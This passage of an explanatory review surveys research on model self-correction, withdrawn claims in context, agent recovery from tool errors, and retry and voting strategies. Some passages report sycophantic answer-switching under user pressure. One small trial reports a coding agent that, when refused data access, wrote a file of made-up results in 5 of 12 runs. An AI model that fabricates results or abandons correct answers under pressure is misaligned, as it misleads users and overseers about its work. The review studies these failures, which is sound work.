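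Models did better with better feedback. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, Llama 4 Maverick solved about 47% when told only that it was wrong and 73.3% with feedback from GPT-4.1 mini. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, its score rose from about 86% to 96.5%. The GPQA scores are less impressive than they look because, with four options, a model that never repeated a rejected answer would get every question right by the fourth try. The researchers found that models often stuck to one or two options even after being told they were wrong.

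Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compared these scores with a target, the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the sound feedback it received. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, after which scores leveled off below the target. Even the best models finished 15% to 25% short on AIME and 3% to 8% short on GPQA. Models did worst on an unfamiliar kind of multiplication based on the rules for base-16 numbers, where none scored above 20%.

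The researchers then had OpenAI's o4-mini classify Claude 3.7 Sonnet's remaining failures by cause. On four sets of questions, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback, and at most 31% to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. The researchers call this "feedback resistance", which may be too strong. A model can identify its mistake and still be unable to do the next step, and its final answer would look the same as if it had ignored the feedback.

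Several plausible explanations for the shortfall in improvement failed. Models that were more confident in their first answers did not improve less. Answers on familiar topics, as measured by Wikipedia page views, were no harder to correct than answers on obscure ones. The number of reasoning steps a problem required made little difference. Different models got stuck on different questions, so a few impossible problems can't be the cause.

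Making the output more random in each round helped little. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any that had already proved wrong helped more, but scores still fell short of the target, so repetition is only part of the problem. The old attempts could be another part, since every retry included them in the prompt.

### Do newer models use feedback better?

The best language models correct their mistakes, at least when software lists every fault. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write short texts to exact specifications, such as a fixed number of words or a particular word in a particular position. After each draft, software reported everything still wrong with it, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but others did much worse, including DeepSeek V4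 Flash at 74.0% and Qwen3 1.7B at 17.4%.

Model size predicted performance poorly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.8%, compared with 56.0% for Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large. Llama also did much better than other small models when they started from the same draft, so its lead came from revising better.

Depending on the task, 79% to 90% of failed attempts contained an exact repeat of an earlier draft. To test whether the old conversation was responsible, the researchers took cases in which Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B had begun repeating themselves and removed all but the latest draft and feedback. Both models became much more likely to write something new on the next try, by 42 and 49 percentage points. But final success rose by only 10.8 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and by 5.0 points for GLM, to 8.3%. With other models and tasks, removing the history sometimes made repetition worse.

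This is weaker than a restart because the latest faulty draft was still there. It does show that a model can escape a loop without solving the problem, since a model that can't count words reliably will write a new draft with a different wrong length.

Feedback on real work is rarely so complete. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of feedback with fresh attempts on tasks that require specialist knowledge. A grading model scored the answers against a list of requirements, and the researchers counted how many of the first answer's missed requirements the best later attempt satisfied. The results combine five models, each tested on 30 tasks.

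| What the model reads before trying again | Missed requirements later satisfied |
|---|---|
| The original task only | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a verdict that they failed | 34.4% |
| Its earlier answers and a critique from a model that hadn't seen the requirements | 36.8% |
| Its earlier answers and a critique from a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

Knowing that an answer had failed helped no more than trying again, and neither did a critique by someone who didn't know the task's requirements. A critique by someone who did know them roughly doubled the number of repairs. Much of its value probably came from revealing requirements that the model could not easily have guessed. For example, one task required a women's strength coach to turn down a man and say explicitly that his gender was the reason. The analyst's definition of "active" in the running example is another such requirement.

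The table shows that a specific correction beats a plain restart on such tasks. But it has no row for a fresh attempt with the critique's information in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether a correction beats that too.

Telling a model only that its answer is wrong can be enough if the model can find the error itself. On programming tasks, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that its code had failed worked better than independent attempts, while two weaker models gained almost nothing.

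Models also ignored good feedback. Across 842 revisions on four sets of tasks, Yen and colleagues found that 22% dealt with none of the points raised, 34% dealt with some and 44% dealt with all. In one case, GPT-5.2 was playing an adviser on side jobs and had been told to decline unrelated questions, but it answered one about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. After feedback that it should have declined, it kept answering the question and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions. Some revisions that dealt with every point still failed because they broke something that had been right.

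Feedback also helped in other studies, and weaker models needed it more. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model asked to improve flawed answers fixed 70% of the problems without the user's feedback and 89% with it. For a small model, the figures were 26% and 53%. Reasoning seems to help models benefit from repeated feedback. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that two reasoning models kept improving over several rounds, while two models without reasoning often stopped improving after one or two.

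PaLM 2 repaired more of its mistakes when researchers showed it where they were, but Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, found that location alone can help very little. Two models played 50 text-based games in which software rejected invalid moves. Feedback that gave the location of the error, the invalid value and the permitted alternatives raised success by 42 to 44 points over the ordinary error message. Without the alternatives, most of that gain disappeared. By the same logic, "your definition of active is wrong" would help the analyst less than "by active I mean they placed an order in March".

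### What does a changed answer tell the user?

Suppose a user objects without knowing the right answer, and the model changes its mind. If one of the two answers is right, the odds that it is the new one are

$$\frac{P(\text{new answer right})}{P(\text{old answer right})} = \frac{1-a}{a} \times \frac{r}{h}$$

where $a$ is the chance that the old answer was right before the user objected. The second fraction, the rescue rate divided by the harm rate, measures what the change itself is worth as evidence. If it is above 1, the change favors the new answer. If it is below 1, the change favors the old one.

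For Qwen in the trivia test, the ratio is about 0.3. If its first answer had an 80% chance of being right, a changed answer has only a 7% chance of being an improvement. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the planted calculations, the ratio is 9.5, and with the same 80% starting chance, a changed answer has a 70% chance of being an improvement. A user who sees only "You're right, the answer is larger" can't tell which of these cases applies.

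A model's apology doesn't help its accuracy much. In the FlipFlop experiment, Llama 2 7B apologized in 93% of conversations and lost 13.7 points of accuracy, while Claude 2 apologized in 13.5% and lost 24.8 points.

Written work is a better sign, as long as it goes all the way to the answer. In the arithmetic replies Huang and Zhang examined, models that restarted the calculation almost never made a mistake in the rounds they wrote out. When the answer was wrong, the error was usually in a final value the model stated after it had stopped writing out steps. A user who can't check every step can at least check whether the steps reach the answer.

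Without such work to check, the user has two conflicting answers and little reason to prefer the newer one. Objecting again puts more pressure on the model but adds no evidence for either answer. The user learns more by asking the question in a new conversation, without mentioning either answer or which one they favor.

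## Does telling a model to ignore earlier messages work as well as deleting them?

A user who notices a mistake in a conversation can tell the model to disregard it. This takes one sentence and keeps everything useful in the transcript, so if it worked as well as deletion, there would be little reason to restart. The RECAP experiment gives one reason to doubt that it does, because GPT-4o did worse when the full task was restated in the old conversation than when it was stated in a new one. But the requirements in RECAP had arrived in pieces, which may have caused separate problems. A more direct test is to put one false claim into a conversation, withdraw it, and measure how much it still influences the model.

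### Withdrawing a false claim

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, ran this test with multiple-choice questions. One asks whether toads are frogs, and the model first chooses the right answer, "Yes, toads are technically frogs". The user then argues for "No, toads and frogs are different species", first as a guess, then more confidently, and finally as definitely correct, and the model switches to that answer. When the user asks it to ignore this preference and rely on factual knowledge, it still chooses the wrong answer.

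To measure the lasting effect, Shnaidman compared the probability that a model gave to the user's wrong answer, $w$, after the withdrawal and in a clean conversation:

$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}}(w) - p_{\text{clean}}(w)$$

On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B assigned the wrong answer an average probability of 17% in a clean conversation, 90% after the strongest pressure, and 67% after the user asked it to ignore the pressure. The probability after that request was therefore still 50 percentage points higher than in a clean conversation.

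The experiment tested seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Each model answered 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which covers harder material in many subjects. That makes 14 pairs of model and question set.

A method counted as restoring a pair only if it met five conditions. The probability of the wrong answer had to return to within 2.5 percentage points of its value in a clean conversation. Accuracy could be at most 1 point below its clean value, and the probability of the right answer at most 2.5 points below. The other two conditions required that the model not become much less decisive.

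| Method | What the model reads | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reset | The whole history, then a request to ignore the user's preference | 2 |
| Retraction | The whole history, then the user's admission that the claim was wrong | 2 |
| System-level reset | The whole history, plus a system instruction to ignore unsupported claims | 2 |
| Self-verification | The whole history, then an instruction to check which option is correct | 3 |
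| Neutral summary | A note that the conversation discussed some options but verified no claims, then the question | 11 |
| Rebuilding the facts | The question and options, with a statement that earlier user claims are excluded | 12 |
| Full removal | The question alone, or the question with a request to reset | 14 |

### How badly do verbal resets fail?

The perfect score for full removal was close to guaranteed, because one version used the same wording as the clean prompt and the other added only a request to reset the conversation. The result confirms that the lasting effect comes from the old messages, but it is little evidence of how well restarts work in practice, where the user also has to carry over whatever was useful.

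The four verbal methods failed in at least 11 of 14 pairs. Even admitting plainly that the claim was wrong worked no better than asking the model to ignore it.

Counting how many pairs pass understates how much verbal resets help. Averaged over all 14 pairs, the strongest pressure raised the probability of the wrong answer from about 10% to 85%, and an ordinary reset lowered it to 40%, undoing about three fifths of the increase. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 10.7% after the reset, close to the 9.6% in a clean conversation, but it still failed because its accuracy was 66.6% instead of 70.0%. The criterion also seems sensitive to wording, since the neutral summary failed for three pairs even though it never mentioned the false answer.

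The results depended heavily on the questions. After an ordinary reset on TruthfulQA, the gap was between −0.06 and 0.04 for four of the seven models. On MMLU-Pro, it was at least 0.18 for every model and as high as 0.73. The models got only about 37% of the MMLU-Pro questions right in a fresh conversation, so they may have had little knowledge to fall back on. But uncertainty can't explain everything, because the wrong answers that the models had found least plausible had an average probability of 0.01% in a fresh conversation and 23% after a reset.

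The length of the history doesn't explain the effect either. The gap was −0.007 after neutral histories with the same number of turns, compared with 0.303 after histories with pressure. It was 0.165 when the wrong answer was mentioned once without any argument for it, and still 0.072 when a message said that this answer was incorrect or unsupported.

In the histories where the user applied pressure, the model had also replied after each claim, often agreeing. Shnaidman notes that the experiment therefore can't separate the influence of the user's claims from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its own answers. The conversations were scripted, and some exploratory tests with open-ended answers gave weaker and less consistent results.

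### Why withdrawn text still matters

Deleting only some of the pressure narrowed the gap but didn't close it. For five pairs with large gaps, Shnaidman removed the pressure one turn at a time, starting with the strongest. The average gap fell from 0.46 to 0.41 after the first removal and to 0.28 after the second, which left only the user's tentative suggestion that the wrong answer might be right. The gap reached zero only when that turn was removed too.

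Even a single sentence can keep some influence after an explicit correction. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) used short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and measured how likely a model was to continue with each day. In the control, the first sentence was about a dinner on Thursday, so both versions mentioned the same days. In eight of nine models with up to 70 billion parameters, the odds of the old day over the new one were about 1.8 to 10 times higher with the overridden statement than in the control. Because this is a relative increase, a model could still favor the correct day.

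The researchers then stopped the models from drawing directly on the first sentence when they wrote the answer. In six of the nine models, the old value still influenced the answer. This influence disappeared when the researchers stopped all later text from drawing on the first sentence, so in these models the old value had reached the answer through later text, including the correction itself. This suggests that a correction at the end of a conversation may not work like deletion, because the model processes the correction in light of the claim it is supposed to cancel.

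Labeling reasoning as wrong doesn't remove its influence either. Cheng and colleagues showed reasoning models wrong solutions, which lowered their accuracy even when the prompt said the solutions were wrong. Training the models for this situation and cleaning up the context both helped, but neither fully restored the accuracy the models had without the wrong solutions.

Old information can interfere with a model's answers even if it was once correct. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 items and asked for the latest value of each. As the number of updates grew, the models increasingly returned old values. Telling them to forget all earlier updates to an item improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and many of the wrong answers were now values given just before that instruction.

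An artificial break between tasks worked better. The researchers inserted a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values and the model gave them. They then added a new request with the remaining updates. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash handled 150 updates about as well as it had handled 30 to 45 without one. Accuracy still fell as updates accumulated. The study used models from early 2025.

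### Do larger and newer models recover?

*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) reports the closest test on larger models. The researchers first checked that a model could answer a factual question in two wordings. A simulated user then pressed for a false answer until the model accepted it. From that point, they tried several continuations separately, so that one could not affect another.

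Six models with 20 to 120 billion parameters accepted the user's false answer in 87 cases. When the user told them to set aside the user's claims and answer again from their own knowledge, they gave the right answer in 79 of those cases. In a fresh conversation, they did so in 75, so here the instruction worked about as well as deleting the earlier messages.

Deleting earlier messages helped Llama 3.2 3B much more than telling it to ignore them. With an instruction to disregard earlier claims, Llama recovered in 16 of 46 cases when the whole history remained and in 41 when the researchers removed it. Qwen3.5 4B recovered in 27 of 31 cases with the history and 29 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qwen is only slightly larger than Llama, so size doesn't fully explain why deletion helped Llama so much more.

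These results are more encouraging than Shnaidman's partly because the questions were easier. Every model had already answered each question correctly twice, whereas Shnaidman included questions that the models couldn't answer even in a clean conversation. The large models also rarely gave in, doing so on 4% to 22% of the questions they could answer, so the sample is small, with 87 cases from six models. The wording of the last message also differed between the two conditions.

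Larger models can also be affected. In a separate test, two GPT-OSS models repeated the false answer in 13 of 32 cases when the history contained the user's claims, and in 1 of 32 when the history was neutral. Telling a model to ignore earlier messages seems most likely to work when the model is strong and can already answer the question correctly, but the user often can't tell whether it can.

### Can trusted evidence replace deletion?

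A user can give the model better information instead of removing the false claim. Shnaidman tested this by keeping the entire history and adding text labeled as trusted evidence to the reset message. Accuracy rose from 36.8% with an ordinary reset to 92.9%, and the model chose the user's wrong answer in 4.3% of cases, down from 41.2%.

But the evidence came from the benchmark's reference material or correct answers. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 90.3% with the evidence, compared with about 37% for the same models in a fresh conversation. Most of that gain must therefore have come from telling the models something they didn't know, rather than from removing the effects of pressure. The result shows that a model can use good evidence despite a false claim in the history, but not what happens with the incomplete evidence that a user or search system would find.

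Evidence may also do little if the false claim is still being made. Dutta and colleagues gave three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters a message that repeated a false claim alongside verified evidence against it. The models answered correctly in 24 of 115 cases. When a message made a true claim without evidence, they answered correctly in 108. These models mostly followed whatever the latest message claimed. In Shnaidman's test, the user had dropped the false claim before presenting the evidence, which probably helped.

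### When the old messages record a failure

In the experiments so far, the history is mainly a source of error, but it can also contain things the model needs to know, such as what it has already tried. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied agents whose tool calls had failed. A tool call is a request from a model to another program, for example to read a file or look up an order.

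The right response depends on the error. After a temporary failure, such as a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the call. If the error message shows that a value is wrong, the agent should correct the value and try again. If the program denies permission, the agent should stop and tell the user.

The researchers tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They varied whether the failed call and its error message stayed in the history. They also varied where they put extra help, which was a note describing the call and quoting the error, followed by a sentence of guidance on what to do next.

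| Condition | Failed call and error message | Help |
|---|---|---|
| As sent | Kept | None |
| Guidance beside the error | Kept | Guidance only, after the error message |
| Exchange removed | Removed | Note and guidance, normally added to the user's original request |
| Exchange kept, new message | Kept | Note and guidance in a new user message |
| Exchange removed, new message | Removed | Note and guidance in a new user message |

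Removing the exchange often worked well. With the original conversation, five of the six models in the first study retried a call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases. When the note and guidance replaced the exchange, all six retried every time. But the guidance was important, because with the note alone, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after an unrecoverable error in 30% of cases, down from 100% with the original conversation.

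The Llama models had a more serious problem. With the conversation unchanged, Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors. When the note and guidance replaced the failed exchange, it stopped after 2%, despite guidance that retrying would not help and that it should tell the user. When the failed exchange stayed and the same note and guidance followed in a new message, it stopped every time.

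The smaller Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever stopped calling tools even with the original history, so removal did not cause its problem. It stopped in 98% of cases after the same change, which kept the exchange and put the help in a new message. In a follow-up test, adding the stronger instruction "Do not call any tool again" left the number of cases where it stopped at 0 of 60, while showing it three of its own failed calls raised that number to 58.

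On average, keeping the exchange and adding a new message beat deleting it by 3.9 percentage points among smaller models and 5.3 among larger ones. Nearly all of this advantage came from the two Llama models. Without them, the differences were −0.1 and −0.2 points, so the choice mattered little for most models in these short, invented tasks.

Whether a failed exchange stays in the conversation may matter more when the conversation is longer. The researchers inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions and tested one model from each size group. Qwen3.6-27B chose a correct action in 57.8% of cases when the failed exchange stayed and 45.6% when it didn't. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the figures were 55.6% and 51.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference for Qwen3.6-27B is also uncertain, because it shrank to 6.7 points, which could be due to chance, when a response counted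 only if it contained no other tool calls.

In a small trial, keeping the exchange and adding help also made a coding agent more honest about a failure. The agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the help, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a results file. Without the help, it reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a file of made-up results in 5. The trial had only six tasks, each run with two models.

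### What makes a failed call different from a false claim?

A model loses nothing when the claim that toads are not frogs is deleted, because the claim is false. But deleting the record of a refused tool call removes true information that the model can't work out from the original request. Without that record, the natural next step is often to make the same call again. Woo and colleagues cite Gumaan's study of very small models, in which retrying from a clean context, without the failed attempt, led to the most repeated calls.

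The form of the record seems to matter, as well as the information it contains. Llama-3.3-70B stopped when it saw its own failed call in the history, but not when it read a note describing the same failure. The note repeated the call and the error in full, so lost information can't be the whole explanation. The researchers did not establish the cause. If a user summarizes a failure for a new conversation, the summary may therefore not have the same effect as the original record.

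Dutta and colleagues show more clearly how starting fresh can lose information. They tested an automatic rule for cases where a user's message led a model to change its answer. The rule posed the question to the same model in two fresh conversations, worded differently in each. If the two answers agreed, it kept that answer, and otherwise it gave none. This removed the only 2 cases in 200 in which a false answer had persisted. But on a separate set of 200 genuine corrections, the number of correct final answers fell from 163 to 0, because the fresh conversations contained neither the correction nor the evidence for it.

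Models can lose ordinary facts from earlier messages too. In *Lost with a Map* (2026), blocking eight models' access to the passage that introduced a relevant value cut their accuracy from 47–61% to 20–24%. Blocking other passages of the same length made almost no difference.

The harm a false claim does also depends on how the conversation presents it. In Dutta and colleagues' study, two small models repeated a false claim in 13 of 167 cases when the history presented it as an unverified quotation, and in 70 when the user had asserted it and the model had agreed. A record that someone suggested a wrong answer is at least true, but leaving the answer out is still safer if the model doesn't need it.

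A single conversation can contain both misleading and useful messages. Suppose the analyst first insists on a wrong definition of "active", and the database then denies access to the orders table. An instruction to ignore everything so far also covers the denial, and the wrong definition may still have some influence on the model. Deleting everything removes the definition, but the model will probably write another query that the database rejects, because the record of the denial is gone too.

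## What do fresh attempts achieve, and where do they stop helping?

Starting again removes a wrong answer from the context, but it also gives the model a second attempt, which would help even if old answers did no harm. To judge how much a restart helps, we need to know how much the second attempt achieves on its own.

If each attempt is right with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

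$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose again that the model interprets "active" the way the analyst meant it 27% of the time. With five fresh attempts, there is a 79% chance that at least one query counts the customers who bought something. The analyst expects a figure near 1,900, so they would recognize the right answer. Someone with no idea of the figure couldn't tell which of the five answers to use.

### When something can check the answers

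Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem on math and programming tasks and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% in one attempt and 56% within 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% in one attempt. Five attempts from the DeepSeek model also fixed more bugs than one attempt from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6% against 26.7%) for about a fifth of the price.

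A fix counted if it passed the project's own tests, but such tests can be wrong. In 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same code. Brown and colleagues checked 122 problems from CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems, and found that 35 had a supposedly correct solution that failed the tests.

Tests that pass wrong answers set a limit that more attempts can't raise. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and the tests pass every right program and 5% of the wrong ones. Someone who keeps drawing programs until one passes will end up with a right one in

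$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 69\%$$

of cases, however many attempts they can afford. The same goes for a person who keeps asking until an answer looks right.

Rare answers also take many attempts to find. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and at 0.1% it needs about 3,000. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once the easy problems are solved, each new one often takes exponentially more computation.

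The formula above applies to one problem at a time. Using a model's average accuracy for $p$ makes repeated attempts look better than they are. If a model always solves one problem and never solves another, its average accuracy is 50%, and the formula gives a 97% chance of success within five attempts, but the true figure is still 50%. The error always goes in this direction when problems differ in difficulty, because $(1-p)^k$ curves upward, so its average over the problems is higher than its value at the average $p$.

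### When the user can only take a vote

Without a verifier, a user can still take the most common answer. If a question has two possible answers, at least three of five attempts will be right with probability

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}p^i(1-p)^{5-i}$$

Voting raises 60% accuracy to 68%, but lowers 40% accuracy to 32%. As votes are added, accuracy approaches 100% in the first case and zero in the second. If the analyst's model has only two possible readings of "active", at least one of five attempts uses the right reading 79% of the time, but that reading wins the vote only 13% of the time.

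When many answers are possible, the right one can win a vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and whose wrong answers scatter over many values, so a vote usually finds the right answer. In general, voting makes the model's most common answer win more reliably, whether or not it is right.

Wang and colleagues introduced this method, self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), for models that reason step by step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K.

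But voting stops improving long before coverage does. When Brown and colleagues increased Llama 3 8B's attempts at competition math problems from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best result from voting, or from a second model that scored the answers, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Some of the rare right answers could be lucky, but the researchers read 105 right solutions to easier problems and found sound reasoning in more than 90%.

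On hard questions, a vote among several attempts can do worse than a single attempt. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared the two for two small models on science questions from GPQA. Althoubi (2026) reports in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that voting lowered the expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. These percentages count every question where accuracy fell, however small the loss, so the overall score may fall less sharply. Neither agreement among the first few samples nor the model's uncertainty about its words showed which questions to avoid voting on.

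### Why the same wrong answer keeps winning

Attempts often share a cause of error, such as a misleading phrase in the prompt or a gap in the training data. Votes then carry less information than their number suggests. If the errors of any two attempts have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ attempts are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth only 2.6. Adding more can't take the figure above $1/\rho$, or 3.3 in this case. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a related limit for questions with two answers. With unlimited votes, the chance of a wrong majority settles at the chance that the shared cause has pushed the accuracy of each attempt below one half.

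Nitarach tried to make the attempts less alike by prompting for different strategies, such as working backwards or starting with small cases. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, made eight attempts at each of 50 olympiad-level problems, and a vote among the attempts picked the final answer. When all eight attempts used the same prompt, the model averaged 39.3 correct answers, and no mix of strategies reliably beat that.

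The paper's explanation is that the errors were already uncorrelated, since every estimate of the correlation came out negative. But its estimator compares the votes on a problem with their own average, so it always equals $-1/(N-1)$ for $N$ votes, and the estimates are no evidence either way. GPT-OSS-120B produced at least one right answer within 20 attempts on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, so some of the shortfall came from choosing a wrong answer when a right one was available. A smaller version of the model scored 31 with 8 attempts but 26 with 32 attempts, because the competition's time limit left less time for each one.

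#### Do reasoning models change this?

Althoubi tested whether written reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Qwen3 models can answer with or without it, using the same weights, which rules out differences in training. Two sizes of the model answered problems from five benchmarks eight times each. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers match:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

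Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number that give answer $a$. For example, if three of four wrong answers are "12", $C$ is 0.5.

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched more often with reasoning switched on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. A reasoning model makes fewer mistakes and may get different problems wrong, but the pattern held in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could limit to problems both versions got wrong.

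On MATH-500, voting over eight attempts instead of making one added 1.1 points for four reasoning models and 3.5 for four models without reasoning. But the reasoning models had fewer errors left to fix, and voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors in both groups. Reasoning makes the errors harder to outvote and leaves fewer questions on which a vote could change the result. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't clearly beat a plain vote in any of 280 tests.

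Other recent studies also find little to gain from voting when the first answer is already good:

- Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, had eight reasoning models answer questions from the US law school admission test five times each. Five of the models got 97% to 99% of 1,037 questions right the first time, and their few wrong answers usually came up in all five samples, so voting had almost nothing to fix.
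- In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), voting over three identical requests about legal documents changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 points. A vote can also overrule an isolated right answer.
- *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the gains level off early and that accuracy sometimes falls with many samples.

Asking different models may not get around this, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On questions like these, a second opinion that agrees with the first is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A vote by 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, though a user wouldn't know in advance which model was best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions,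 but with 15 models choosing from a short list of options, some of those answers must have been guesses.

### Finding the right answer among several attempts

In programming, even a few examples of correct behavior can be much more useful for choosing between attempts than a vote or the model's own judgment. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five cheaper reasoning models each write three programs per problem for 100 competition problems. At least one program was right in 457 of the 500 sets. The researchers then tried several ways of choosing a program from each set.

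| How the program was chosen | Right answers, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| The same model reads all three and picks one | 376 |
| The same, but with the first complete program kept if the model fails to pick one | 437 |
| The program that passes the most examples in the problem statement | 453 |

Running the examples found nearly every correct program and cost less than asking the model, even though the hidden tests that decided the score were more thorough than the examples. Much of the model's poor performance as a judge came from failing to return a usable choice, perhaps because it ran out of room to answer.

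The math problems came with no examples to run. Across the five models, the researchers had 292 usable sets of three answers. Voting gave the right answer for 182 sets and letting the model choose gave it for 186, a difference that could be due to chance. If the model failed to pick an answer, the researchers kept the first complete one. Voting cost 12% to 21% less.

Someone willing to pay for several attempts could instead pay for a better model. On the 60 math problems in the test, Claude Opus 5.5 got 57 right in one attempt, at an average cost of $0.10 per problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 46 right in one attempt and 52 with three attempts and a choice among them, which cost $0.18 at the provider's peak price.

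### The case for retrying in a clean context

All these attempts were fresh. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) uses a simple probability model of an agent to compare fresh attempts with retries that keep the failures in the context.

The agent must complete $T$ steps in a row. In a clean context, each step fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$, so an attempt succeeds with probability $p_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T$. After a failed attempt, its record stays in the context and each step fails with a higher probability, $\varepsilon_1$, so every later attempt succeeds with the lower probability $p_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$.

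For $K$ attempts to fail, the first must fail and so must the $K-1$ that follow it. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P_{\text{same context}} = 1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

If the agent starts each attempt in a clean context, all of them succeed with probability $p_0$:

$$P_{\text{clean}} = 1-(1-p_0)^K$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the advantage of restarting:

$$(1-p_0)\left[(1-p_1)^{K-1}-(1-p_0)^{K-1}\right]$$

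Since $p_1$ is smaller than $p_0$, $1-p_1$ is larger than $1-p_0$, and so the bracket is positive whenever there are at least two attempts. As long as the first attempt can fail at all, clean restarts win. (The proof in the paper has $p_1$ and $p_0$ the wrong way round at one point, but the theorem is correct.)

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that a failure makes the next attempt worse. But if a failed attempt gives the agent useful information, $p_1$ could be higher than $p_0$. The bracket would then be negative, and the agent should keep the old context. The algebra doesn't determine which case is more common, so the theory depends on the evidence for $p_1$.

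#### How good is the evidence?

Yang takes that evidence from Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*. Verdent is a coding agent, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues. The agent resolved 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. With $p_0 = 0.761$ and $p_1 = 0.113$, the model of retrying gives

$$1 - 0.239 \times 0.887^2 \approx 81.2\%$$

while three clean attempts would give

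$$1 - 0.239^3 \approx 98.6\%$$

Clearing the context gains 17.4 points. Assuming eight steps per task, this gain implies that a failed attempt makes each later step 7.1 times as likely to fail.

The match with Verdent's 81.2% tells us nothing, because Yang calculated $p_1$ from that figure:

$$p_1 = 1-\sqrt{\frac{1-0.812}{1-0.761}} \approx 0.113$$

Some value of $p_1$ will always fit a single number, so a test would need to check whether the same value also predicts a result that was not used to calculate it.

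The same results are equally consistent with no contamination. Suppose that 81.2% of the issues are within the agent's ability and that it resolves these 93.7% of the time, while it never resolves the rest. The first attempt would then succeed in 0.812 × 0.937, or 76.1%, of cases. Three attempts would resolve almost every issue within the agent's ability, bringing the total to 81.2%, and clearing the context would achieve nothing. The two explanations imply different totals after two attempts, with 78.8% resolved if the context causes the failures and 80.9% if some issues are beyond the agent's ability. Verdent doesn't give the result after two attempts.

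Verdent's attempts may not have shared a context. The company describes them as "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" and compares them to programmers' "iterative trials and rollbacks", but it never says that the agent could see its earlier failures.

Some of the issues may also be impossible to pass for reasons unrelated to the agent. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses only the 484 issues it could validate on its own systems.

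Yang's paper includes results from two agents that did start each retry afresh, which provide a check on its method. USEagent, from *Unified Software Engineering Agent as AI Software Engineer* (2025), completed 33.3% of 1,271 programming tasks in one attempt and 49.5% of a random sample of 295 within five. If every task had the same chance of success, five fresh attempts would have completed 86.7%. The other agent, OpenHands, reached 44.1%, compared with the 79.0% expected under the same assumption.

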